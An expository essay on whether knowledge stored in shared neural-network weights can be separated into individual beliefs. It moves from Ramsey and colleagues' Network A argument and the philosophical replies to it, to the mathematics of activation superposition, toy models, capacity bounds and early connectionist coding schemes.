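Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 weights and five biases. Each input encodes a proposition in zeros and ones, with eight units for an animal and eight for something it might have. Ten of the sixteen propositions are true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six are false, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

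Network A needs its hidden units to accept "Fish have fins" and "Dogs have legs" while rejecting "Fish have legs" and "Dogs have fins". The accepted pair uses exactly the same input units as the rejected pair, so if those units fed the output directly, the two pairs would have the same combined total. No threshold could then have both accepted propositions above it and both rejected ones below. Network A is therefore not a linear memory, which matters for the later question of whether its items can be separated.

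The trained network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. Similarity might explain the first answer, because the code for "Cats have legs" differs in only two units from the code for "Cats have fleas", which the network had learned to accept. But "Cats have scales" is just as close to "Cats have paws", another accepted proposition, and the network rejected it. Two items are a small test, but they suggest that the network had learned more than a list of answers.

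Each of Network A's answers depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to the answers for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. If Clouseau's memory were like this, there would be no fact about whether he had used the hotel belief or the train belief.

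Network B, meant to make the point more vivid, was trained on one more proposition than Network A, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would store the new proposition by adding one node and its links. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences can be identified as the new proposition. Stich had already used a similar contrast in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, with the example of someone who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante. A symbolic model adds a negation sign to one stored sentence, while a network readjusts weights throughout.

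Psychologists assume that people who believe that dogs have fur share a property that can be used in generalisations about what they will say and do. Philosophers call such a property projectable. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable property that connectionist theory can describe.

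The comparison is weaker evidence about storage than it looks. Back-propagation normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would usually differ almost everywhere too. One can also list the four hidden units, with their weights, in any of 24 orders without changing any answer. Widespread differences between A and B therefore don't show that the seventeenth proposition caused them, or that its contribution cannot be isolated.

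### Three places where the beliefs might be

Some critics objected that such networks are hopeless models of human memory. Daniel Dennett and others doubted that they would scale to thousands of propositions. Others complained that Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark, while a network needs extensive retraining. Defenders of the thesis replied that a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so the thesis survives even if the networks fail as models. That is correct, but it leaves open what human beliefs are like. The worry about scale, at least, no longer holds, since even the small transformers of Basareh and colleagues memorised tens of thousands of facts.

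According to the more important objections, the network may contain separate beliefs after all. One objection is that they may be stored in a discrete code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory and link them in complicated ways, so that even a complete list of the memory's contents wouldn't make it obvious where the sentence is. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument against such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they thought critics had to show that one was likely. Researchers have since begun to look for such codes in trained weights.

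Another suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation this proposition produces in the hidden units. For Network A, which has four hidden units, the pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12). The reply is that beliefs last much longer than these patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but have rarely thought about it. They also hold many beliefs at once, whereas the network has at most one pattern at a time. This reply seems right, and it depends only on the difference between weights and activations. A feature in a present-day model's activations is just as short-lived, so it could at most be a sign of something lasting in the weights.

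Ned Block and Frank Jackson made the last suggestion, which is that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) whatever its current input. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions persist, but objected that they are not separable from one another. When a network reacts to one proposition, they could see no way to make sense of saying that its disposition to react to a second proposition did or didn't play a part. So Clouseau's two beliefs could not be two such dispositions.

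The argument depends mostly on this last reply, which is the least well supported of the three. The reply is that the dispositions are inseparable because they depend on the same weights. The main question is whether that follows, but several published replies to the argument dispute other steps.

### Replies that change what a belief is

Van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, accepted that the networks contain no discrete beliefs, but he argued that if a successful model of memory contains nothing like a belief, this is evidence that philosophers were wrong about what beliefs are. Gilbert Ryle had described a belief as a tendency to behave in many different ways that depend heavily on context. For Dennett, a belief is an abstract state that an observer ascribes to a whole system in order to predict its behaviour. On either view, nobody should expect to find a belief in the weights.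 Van Gelder admitted that the mind is then more than the inner processing that causes behaviour, so cognitive science is not the science of the mind.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argued that people who talk about beliefs may be committed only to there being some machinery that makes such talk true, in which case no discovery about networks could refute them. Or they may be committed to machinery that is divided belief by belief. That commitment could turn out to be false, but he found no good evidence that ordinary talk involves it. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, took the more moderate view that the beliefs people ascribe to one another depend partly on other beliefs and are discrete only to a degree.

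Andy Clark went further in his book *Associative Engines* and denied that beliefs have to be "straightforwardly causally potent". He required instead that a believer be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept and have conscious experiences involving it. Stich (1994) reviewed the book in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* and objected that his cat probably couldn't recognise such mistakes, though his family would insist that it had beliefs. He added that nobody can find out what ordinary people think beliefs are just by thinking about it, and that he was as guilty of trying as Clark.

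Stich had by then also come to doubt the last step of his own argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he observed that even if ordinary psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are none. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but they were talking about real planets. To conclude that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist also needs a theory of how words refer. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, almost any mistaken theory turns out to be about nothing. If it refers to whatever natural kind its users vaguely had in mind, phlogiston could be said to exist and to be oxygen. Stich came to suspect that no theory between these two is correct, and that eliminativism is therefore neither true nor false.

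Smolensky compared symbolic and subsymbolic models to classical and quantum mechanics. Stich replied that classical mechanics is, strictly speaking, false. But he accepted that one theory can replace another without eliminating what the older theory was about, and he said that whether it does so in a given case is a judgment call. Clapin argued that a network like A can supplement an explanation in terms of beliefs rather than compete with it, even if nobody can pick out symbols inside the network.

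These replies may well succeed in defending the existence of separate beliefs. But they mostly don't challenge weight-level holism, because a network could hold its knowledge in its weights as a whole whatever the right theory of belief is.

### Replies about causes in the network

Egan attacked the inference from "no separate part" to "no causal role". It depends on the assumption that a representation must be a discrete part to cause anything, which nobody had argued for. She compared beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with one effect, even though the complex of molecules that realises it may not be a natural unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a cause even though the weights that realise it form no natural unit in connectionist theory. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, likewise argued that a good higher-level description can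 group together physically quite different mechanisms.

The analogy is enough to block the inference, but it gives no way to find out which belief Clouseau used. Clark had proposed a test for that. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She would still have dialled without her belief that cats have fur, but not without her belief that there had been a crash, so only the crash belief was a cause of the call. The test doesn't require either belief to have a separate location. Stich answered that the test fails in cases like Clouseau's. Suppose the train belief led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, the hotel belief might have come to mind and led him to the same conclusion. The train belief would then fail Clark's test, although it was the cause.

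The most direct reply to the argument is a network that Forster and Saidel (1994) built as a counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took the underlying idea to be that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan says one can add or delete a single representation in this network even though that representation is distributed. Ramsey answered that no feature of their model is truly distributed and also acts separately. It is easier to see what counts as a separate item in shared weights when the arithmetic is simple.

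### Overlapping things that come apart

The scattered sentences in a computer's memory show that an item can be spread out and still be removable. But they are only a partial guide to superposed storage, because each memory address normally holds a piece of just one sentence. Sound is a closer comparison. When two notes play together, the air pressure at the listener's ear is at each moment a single number, the sum of what the two notes would produce separately. No part of the wave belongs to only one note. Yet anyone who knows one note's waveform can subtract it, and a filter can separate the notes if they consist of different frequencies. The sum at one moment isn't enough to recover the parts, since 10 could be 7 plus 3 or 6 plus 4. Recovering them also requires knowing one of the parts, or some regularity that distinguishes them.

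Stored traces can be separated in the same way. The memory with eight weights held the value $(1, 1)$ under the key $k_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and the value $(1,-1)$ under the key $k_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$. Subtracting the trace of the first pair gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

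Every weight has changed. But $k_1$ now produces zero, and $k_2$ still produces $(1,-1)$ exactly. Only the first item is gone.

We can use a memory like this to answer the question about Clouseau. Let $k_1$ stand for thinking about the hotel and $k_2$ for thinking about the train, and store the same value $v$, "the butler is lying", with both. The weights are $vk_1^T + vk_2^T$. If the cue is $k_1$, the output is $v$, all of it from the hotel trace. The train trace contributes $(k_2 \cdot k_1)v$, which is zero, so it is inactive even though the signals pass through weights that both traces changed.

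If the cue is $k_1 + k_2$, each trace contributes $v$ and the output is $2v$. Suppose Clouseau draws the conclusion whenever the output is at least $v$. Removing either trace would still leave an output of $v$, so by Clark's test neither belief caused his conclusion. Looking at what each trace contributes gives the more sensible answer that both did.

This depends on dividing the weights into a hotel trace and a train trace, but the same eight numbers can be divided in other ways. Since $k_1 + k_2 = (1,1,0,0)$, one could equally split them into $v(1,0,0,0)^T$ and $v(0,1,0,0)^T$, and then both parts would be active for either cue. The reason to prefer the first division is that the network learned those two pairs. If nobody knew how a network was trained, one would need some other reason to prefer a particular division.

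Keys that are not orthogonal make removal harder. If the second key is $\tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$, the matrix that retrieves both values exactly has rows $(2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 2)$. Subtracting the plain outer product for the first pair would now spoil the second, whose output would become $(0.5, -1.5)$ instead of $(1, -1)$. The right thing to subtract is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

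which produces $(1,1)$ from the first key and zero from the second. The first item still comes out cleanly, but only someone who knows the second key can work out how to do it.

How the keys are related, rather than weight sharing itself, makes an item difficult to remove from a linear memory. The memory becomes inseparable when one key is a weighted sum of the others. That key's output is then the same weighted sum of their outputs, so no change to the weights can alter that output while leaving all the others exactly as they were. When there are more keys than sending units, at least one key must be like this. Even then, a system that only picks the best match from a list might lose one item and keep the rest.

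### What the argument needs in a network like A

Network A is not linear, and its traces are not simple outer products. Its final weights are still the starting weights plus all the changes made in training, and one could in principle sort these changes by the proposition that prompted them. But each change depended on the earlier ones, as with the delta rule, and in Network A its effect also depends on the other changes. Suppose the network has ReLU units, and for some input a hidden unit's total would be 0 without the changes for two propositions. The changes for the first add 2 and the changes for the second subtract 3, so the total is −1 and the activation is 0. Removing the second set of changes raises the activation to 2. Without the first set, removing the second would leave the activation at 0. The second proposition therefore makes no fixed contribution to the activation, because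 its effect depends on the first.

Interactions like this make it possible that the items are inseparable, but don't show that they are. A better experiment than comparing Networks A and B would be to train Network A further, from its finished weights, on all seventeen propositions. If the network met the criterion, the difference between the new weights and the old would be a change that adds "Fish have eggs", and subtracting that change would restore Network A exactly. As long as answers to untrained propositions such as "Cats have legs" also stayed the same, the network would have gained and lost one item, much as Henry lost his belief about the keys. The Clouseau case requires more, because the added change might still affect the network's answers about dogs.

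Ramsey and colleagues need a further premise to conclude from shared weights that a network has no separate beliefs. They must assume that the weights cannot be divided into components, one for each proposition, such that each component can be removed without disturbing the other propositions and contributes to some answers but not others. They did not test this premise on their networks. It could be true of Network A, which has four hidden units, and false of a much larger network, or the reverse.

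"Cats have legs" raises a separate difficulty for anyone looking for such components, because the network gives the right answer without having been trained on this proposition, so there is no trace of it to find. If a correct answer is enough for storage, some of what the network has stored must come from the traces of other propositions. Symbolic theories have a similar problem. Egan points out that they can't store a separate sentence for everything a person believes, so they treat many beliefs as dispositions that rest on a smaller stored core. She adds that nobody has explained how beliefs outside the core come to play a part in reasoning. It would be unfair to require only networks to have a separate component for every such belief.

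### Three strengths of holism

The claim that a network holds its knowledge "as a whole" can mean at least three things. It can mean that an item has no separate location, that is, no set of weights serves only that item. It can mean that an item has no separate causal role, so nobody could remove it alone or find it active while others are idle. Or it can mean that the weights of networks storing the same item share no property that would be useful in a psychological law.

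*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) summarises William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's work on how scientists explain complex systems, which helps to place these claims. Researchers often begin with simple localization, in which they attribute a whole activity to one component, as when Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861. They then tend to move to complex localization, in which several components each do part of the job in sequence, as in Carl Wernicke's division of language among several brain areas. When they discover feedback between the components, they arrive at an integrated system, in which the components constantly affect one another but remain independent enough for researchers to say what each one does.

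These categories were made for tasks such as speech, but their distinctions also apply to single items of knowledge. If an item has no separate location, that rules out only simple localization. The item could still depend on several components that each serve other items too, as in a complex localization or an integrated system. The memory with eight weights has no separate location for either of its items, but each has a separate causal role if the weights are divided in the right way. Much of the evidence from Networks A and B concerns location, but the conclusion about Clouseau requires that items have no separate causal role.

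That stronger claim amounts to denying that the network is even an integrated system as far as its items are concerned. Dense connections are not enough to establish it. Bechtel cites a map of the macaque's visual system with 32 areas and about 300 connections between them, roughly a third of those possible, yet different areas handle colour, shape and movement. He also describes an artificial system in which a gating network chose among three smaller networks. It learned to use one to report where a letter was and another to report which letter it was, although nobody had assigned them these tasks. Both examples show that parts can interact heavily and still have separate roles. But those roles are kinds of task, and neither example shows that a role is ever as narrow as a single belief.

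The claim about a shared property is different because it compares networks with one another. Two computers can store the same sentence at different addresses and in different codes, so their memories have nothing obvious in common, yet each can erase that sentence without erasing anything else. Holism of this kind could therefore be true even if every network had a separate part for each item.

The claim that networks storing the same belief share no simple property of their weights is false for a linear memory. Every matrix $W$ that stores the value $v$ under the key $k$ satisfies $Wk = v$, which for the network with eight weights is two linear equations. The networks that accept "Dogs have fur" also share a property, since their weights and biases all give an output above 0.9 for that input. But in a nonlinear network this condition may pick out a very irregular set of weights, and it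 may only restate that the network gives the right answer. Smolensky later argued that connectionist psychology does have projectable predicates for belief. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel on this point than on causal roles, and he revised what he and his colleagues had said about it.

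## How activations can carry more features than dimensions

Items stored in shared weights can remain separable, and features whose directions overlap in a layer's activations raise a similar problem. Later layers can use such features only if they can still tell them apart. Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $d$ features, with $m$ smaller than $d$. Its activations are again the sum $h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_d w_d$ of the feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. A decoder is a rule that takes $h$ and returns an estimate $\hat f_i$ of each value. Shi and colleagues score it by

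$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\text{variance of } f_i}.$$

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. Their definition of superposition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

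1. Each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set with $R_i^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

The second condition matters because it is easy to crowd directions into a small space. Five arrows in a plane always overlap, but if no decoder can read the five values, the layer has lost information. However, neither condition involves the number of dimensions, so two features 60 degrees apart in a layer of 100 units can satisfy both. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension, which must be above 1 for activation superposition.

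### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and a single unit. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Their directions are $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. One decoder estimates $f_1$ by $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ by $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. The best linear decoder for $f_1$ turns out to be $p + h/2$. For $p = 0.1$ they give:

| $f_1, f_2$ | How often | $h$ | ReLU estimates of $f_1, f_2$ | Best linear estimate of $f_1$ |
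|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 81% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 9% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 9% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 1% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is exact unless both features are active. In that case they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the resulting $h$ from the one produced when neither is active. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so each feature has $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.89 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$. The linear decoder has $R^2 = 1/2$ for every $p$, because half of the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature and a linear decoder cannot remove it.

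The example shows why superposition of independent features needs both a nonlinearity and sparsity (each feature is usually zero). With a linear decoder, each feature causes an error in the other's estimate even when it is active alone. The ReLU removes these errors, but it can't undo a cancellation, so cancellations must be rare. Using the unit for $f_1$ alone and always guessing 0 for $f_2$ gives an average squared error of $p$. Sharing the unit gives $2p^2$, which is smaller if $p$ is below ½.

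If $d$ features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder from $m$ dimensions leaves at least $(d - m)/d$ of their total variance unexplained. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, that is 92.5 percent.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* to show that training actually produces superposition in a network whose true features are known. They didn't present the idea of superposition as new. They generated lists of feature values, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses a list $f$ into $h = Wf$ and tries to rebuild it as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where $W$ is a table of weights, $W^T$ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and $b$ is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

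In one experiment, the network had 20 features to represent in five hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented the five most important ones along orthogonal directions and dropped the others. A comparison model without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to represent more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, usually in pairs with exactly opposite directions, like the two features above.

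The loss function explains this preference. When active features are rare, most of the error that training can reduce comes from inputs with a single active feature. On those inputs, the ReLU sets any negative interference to zero, so the interference adds no error. For example, three directions in a plane at angles of 120 degrees each have a dot product of −½ with the other two. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readouts are $(1, -½, -½)$ and the ReLU makes them $(1, 0, 0)$. If the first two are both active with value 1, the result is $(½, ½, 0)$, which has the right features at half strength. If all three are active with value 1, they cancel and the result is $(0, 0, 0)$.

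With more features, the trained networks arranged them in more complex shapes. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so the network learned slightly negative biases, which reduce small positive interference. It also lengthened the feature vectors to compensate for the biases. When one of the five features was much sparser than the rest, the network did not represent it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

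A larger experiment used 400 features and 30 dimensions. To see how the features shared the space, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each one had:

$$D_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{(w_i \cdot w_1)^2 + (w_i \cdot w_2)^2 + \dots + (w_i \cdot w_d)^2}.$$

A feature orthogonal to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and each feature in an opposite pair has $D_i = ½$. The values clustered at a few fractions. Most equal a shape's number of dimensions divided by its number of corners: ⅔ for a triangle, ¾ for a tetrahedron, ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅜ for a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere.

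Several outside groups replicated the main results. It is less certain that the exact shapes matter, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly peculiar to the toy model. Redwood Research found that the conditions under which features share dimensions change considerably with the activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension without biases, and found that the network can give both features nearly the same direction, instead of opposite ones, when both are important and not very sparse.

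*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves results for a close relative of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and lets features be negative as well as positive. With orthogonal directions, or with no nonlinearity, the largest possible reduction in error relative to a network that always outputs zeros is proportional to the number of hidden dimensions. With overlapping directions and the cube, it grows as the cube of that number, provided that there are enough features and they are sparse enough. For dense features, under fairly mild conditions on their values, this advantage shrinks to at most a constant factor.

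### When features occur together

The toy models mostly used independent features, but features of real text are correlated, which can make interference useful. In an extreme case, two features always have the same value, and both are stored in one dimension with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$. The dot-product readout of the first feature is $½f_1 + ½f_2$, which equals $f_1$ because the two values are the same. Interference from the second feature supplies half of the correct value, so the decoder doesn't need a ReLU to filter it out.

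Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if a linear decoder can recover it within the tolerance. They found linearly superposed features in networks trained on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the network had the same form as the 2022 toy model. With only 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training also penalised large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle. "December" pointed partly in the direction of "Christmas", which helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

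Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, and the regular shapes of the original toy models don't explain them. Linear superposition is less impressive than the number of features suggests, because it works to the extent that the features vary together, so that a few independent quantities determine most of their values. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, it used the circular arrangement with up to five dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it used opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU.

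### How wide the layer must be

The number of features that a layer can carry depends on how many are active at once, usually written $k$, and on the decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied linear decoders that must estimate every feature within a fixed error, whichever $k$ features are active. They proved that a width proportional to $k^2 \log d$ is enough and that the width must grow at least as fast as

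$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k}.$$

The $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which a readout picks up interference of the same sign from $k$ features. Making each overlap smaller than $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total below $\varepsilon$ even then. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ has to grow with $k^2$.

Reading a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it can remove interference in small cases. With the directions $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product with $a$ picks up interference from $b$, but the dot product with $(1, -0.75)$ gives the first feature exactly. However, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues also applies to decoders of this kind.

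They also proved that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't change the worst-case bound. This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where the ReLU made a large difference by improving the estimates of the features' values. Someone who only wants to know which feature is present can use a linear readout with a threshold and conclude that $f_1$ is present if $h$ is above ½. Like the ReLU, this fails only when both features are active.

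A more powerful decoder searches, separately for each input, for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce $h$. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that this search can recover all the values exactly at a width proportional to $k \log(d/k)$ if the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. A single layer can't carry out this search, but a whole transformer might do better, since other researchers have proved that transformers can implement step-by-step decoders of this general type.

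Linear decoders do much better on typical inputs than on the worst ones. Vompa (2026) considered random directions and a fixed set of $k$ active features in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. Interference from different features has random signs and mostly cancels, so the total grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, and a width proportional to $k \log d$ is enough for $d$ features.

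| Decoder | Active features | Sufficient width grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every choice of $k$ | $k^2 \log d$ |
| Linear | A typical choice of $k$ | $k \log d$ |
| Search for sparse values | Every choice of $k$ | $k \log (d/k)$ |

With a million features, 20 of them active at once, and an allowed error of ½, about 103,000 dimensions are enough for every possible input under the construction that Garg and colleagues used. Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 for a 99 percent chance of success on a given set of active features, if there is no other noise. Neither figure is the smallest possible width, and the directions in trained networks aren't chosen at random. But the comparison suggests that a network could read its features well on ordinary inputs even if it misread some rare combinations.

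For a fixed number $k$ of features active at once, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability, adding features also raises the number active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that the total can then grow only in proportion to the width, although more features fit into each dimension the sparser they are. These bounds apply only to reading back values that a layer already represents. Computing new features from those values can require much more width.

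### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because rotating orthogonal feature directions away from the neurons' axes also makes each neuron respond to several features, even though the directions stay orthogonal.

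Networks may avoid such rotations because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which can make it useful to give a feature its own neuron. In a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, no such function acts on each entry separately, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to have a clear meaning.

Features can share neurons by accident, even in a network with an activation function and at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks of this kind, where the random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features and training then preserved the arrangement. It is also difficult to judge what a neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often in the inputs that scored highest along random directions as in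 those that most strongly activated individual neurons. To establish activation superposition, researchers therefore have to examine the feature directions and show that a decoder can read more of them than there are dimensions. They can do this directly in toy models, but in a trained language model they first have to find the features.

### Superposed activations in the 1980s

McClelland and Rumelhart superimposed their memory traces in the connection strengths, but other connectionist models of the same period superposed patterns of activity. The idea is some thirty years older than the work of Arora and colleagues, which *Toy Models of Superposition* cites as the earliest known reference. That work concerns words with several meanings, whose embeddings are approximately weighted sums of a vector for each meaning.

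One early form is coarse coding, which Geoffrey Hinton developed. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts from the simplest scheme, a local representation with one unit for each thing. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad range of things, and the ranges overlap. For example, each unit might respond to any point within a large circle on a surface. A point activates all the units whose circles contain it, and together these units locate it much more precisely than any one of them could.

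David Touretzky and Hinton used this method for the working memory of a network that followed symbolic rules. The memory had only 2,000 units to represent 15,625 possible symbols, each a triple of letters from a 25-letter alphabet. Each unit responded to 216 triples, so a triple activated about 28 units on average. To hold several triples at once, the memory switched on the units for all of them, and a triple counted as present if nearly all of its units were on. This is very close to the modern claim, since there are far more possible items than units, their patterns overlap, and the memory works only if few items are present at once. The main difference is that the patterns don't strictly add, because a unit shared by two stored triples is no more active than a unit used by only one.

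Connectionists also knew that when a network blends several patterns, it can become impossible to recover which ones they were. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe. With four units, the patterns $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ add up to $(1,1,1,1)$, but so do $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$.

Paul Smolensky made addition an explicit rule by representing "A and B" as the representation of A plus the representation of B. Addition alone would give "Ann chases Bob" and "Bob chases Ann" the same representation. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky solved this by multiplying the pattern for each thing by a pattern for its role, such as chaser or chased, and then adding the products. If the role patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, the network can recover the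 thing in each role exactly. The arithmetic is the same as for a memory made of outer products, with the roles as keys, but here the results are activations, which disappear when the network moves on to another sentence. Smolensky had written in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) that this representation "saturates gracefully" as the structures grow.

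In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) treat Smolensky's rule as an early statement of the modern principle. They tested it on a vision model by adding the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture containing both. Ten further examples supported the result, while adding the pictures' pixels did not work in the same way. The test supports the equation for $h$ but not the claim that there are more features than dimensions, because the activations would add equally well if every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

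The phrase "distributed representation" causes some of the confusion because it covers several ideas. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two of them, composition and superposition, using codes that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 for four shapes in four colours. A local code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A second code has four neurons for the colours and four for the shapes. It uses composition, because it represents a green square by combining "green" and "square". A third gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own on-off pattern over four neurons, which is superposition without composition. A fourth uses both, with the colours sharing one group of neurons and the shapes another. For instance, one pair of neurons might together represent "green" and another pair "square".

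According to Olah, composition and superposition compete for the same limited set of activation patterns. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. These can represent every combination of four features, or 16 items that never occur together, but not 16 features that combine freely. Sparse features fall between these extremes because most of their combinations hardly ever occur, which leaves patterns available for other features. If a code represents colour and shape separately, later neurons can easily pick out everything green. The four-neuron code for 16 items generally doesn't allow this with a linear readout, and it can't represent two objects at once without risking confusion. Olah applies the distinction between composition and superposition only to activations and doesn't discuss storage in weights.

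## Cases where one kind of superposition occurs without the other

A layer can carry overlapping features even if each feature has its own weights, and memories can share weights in a network whose layers have dimensions to spare. The two claims differ on almost every point:

| | Superposed storage | Activation superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What adds up | Traces, one for each stored item | Feature directions, each scaled by the feature's value |
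| What holds the sum | The weights | The activations of a layer |
| How long it lasts | Until learning changes the weights | Until the next input |
| What limits the number | The number of weights | The width, the decoder and how many features are active at once |
| When interference appears | When a cue resembles another item's key | When an overlapping feature is active on the same input |
| What would separate the items | Removing one item, or finding it idle, while the others still work | Reading each feature's value from the activations |

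Activation superposition by definition requires more features than dimensions, but superposed storage doesn't require more items than weights. Two items stored in eight weights are superposed if each weight helps store both.

Interference also behaves differently, because stored traces stay in the weights even when the current input doesn't use them. An Alignment Forum post, *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, analyzes a large network that contains many small ones, only a few of which are in use at a time. Signals from the small networks in use leak into the idle ones, whose weights pass them on, and some return as noise in the next layer. This error grows with the square root of the total number of small networks, including idle ones. The number of small networks that the large one can hold is therefore roughly proportional to its number of weights. This limit doesn't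 apply to features that no later layer has to compute with.

### Four small networks

A sum of outer products, $W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + \dots$, can have either kind of superposition, both, or neither. Each key $k_i$ retrieves a value $v_i$, and the keys determine which weights an item uses. For superposition in activations, each key counts as a feature of the sending layer and each value as a feature of the receiving layer.

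Neither claim is true of a lookup table. Give each item its own sending unit, so that the keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the values be $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column belongs to one item, and setting it to zero deletes that item. Each layer represents two features in two dimensions, along orthogonal directions. The code with one neuron for each coloured shape works in the same way. Olah points out that this code can represent any set of coloured shapes at once, such as a red circle with a blue square.

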